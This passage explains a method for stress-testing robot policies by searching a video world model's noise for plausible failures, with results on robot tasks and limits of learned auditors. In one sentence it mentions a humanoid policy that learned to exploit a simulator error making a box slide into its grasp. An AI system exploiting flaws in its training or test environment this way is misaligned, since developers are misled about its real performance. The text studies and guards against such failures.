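The equivalent test for a robot is to run the finished policy on the real machine, but finding rare failures takes many trials. Even after 299 trials without a failure, we could be 95% confident only that the policy fails less than 1% of the time. A video world model can simulate many more attempts, although a few random simulations may also miss a rare failure.

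Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, steer the simulation towards failure. Their world models turn random noise into a video of what would follow a given sequence of actions. With the same starting images and actions, the same noise always produces the same video, so a search over the noise is a search over possible outcomes. The researchers describe a failure in words, such as coffee beans spilling. A vision-language model calculates the probability that the video shows it, and the search adjusts the noise to increase:

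ln(probability of "yes") − ln(probability of "no") + plausibility score

The plausibility score falls as the noise becomes less like ordinary random noise, because unusual noise tends to produce impossible videos. In a simple test with a simulated car whose true behaviour the researchers knew, the search reliably found crashes that could really happen, with few false alarms. Without the plausibility score, it often predicted failures that couldn't happen.

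They then tested the method on recordings of 100 failed attempts at six robot tasks. Given the starting images and the robot's movements, random generation predicted 54% of the failures, while the steered model predicted 94%. The steered model also predicted failures for some attempts that had succeeded. Some of these predictions may be false alarms, but others may have correctly identified risky movements that happened to work.

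The researchers used such predictions to improve a policy. They collected 40 successful demonstrations of each task and gave a demonstration a tenth of its usual weight if steering led to a failure. Success rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task. On every task, the new policy beat one trained on equally weighted demonstrations. This method resembles robust planning because it favours actions that still succeed in the worst outcome the search can find.

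How well a learned model can check a policy trained in a similar model depends on which errors the two models share. Amigo and colleagues' humanoid learned to rely on a model error that made a box slide into its grasp. A second model fitted to the same recordings could contain the same error, and would then show a success whatever the noise. Seo and colleagues found a related limit when they steered a driving model that had no collisions in its training data. The model couldn't produce a collision, and in one example the other vehicle disappeared. Their plausibility score can't detect such errors because it checks only whether the noise is typical for the model, not whether the resulting video is physically possible.

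An auditing model is therefore more useful if its data include failures, especially the trained policy's own, and come from a different source than the original model's data. Even then, its result isn't a fair estimate of the policy's value, because a search for the worst outcome favours errors that make the policy look bad, just as a planner's search favours errors that make it look good. Developers can test a predicted failure on the real robot. A search that finds no failure is less informative, because it explores only outcomes near its random starting point and looks only for failures that someone thought to describe.
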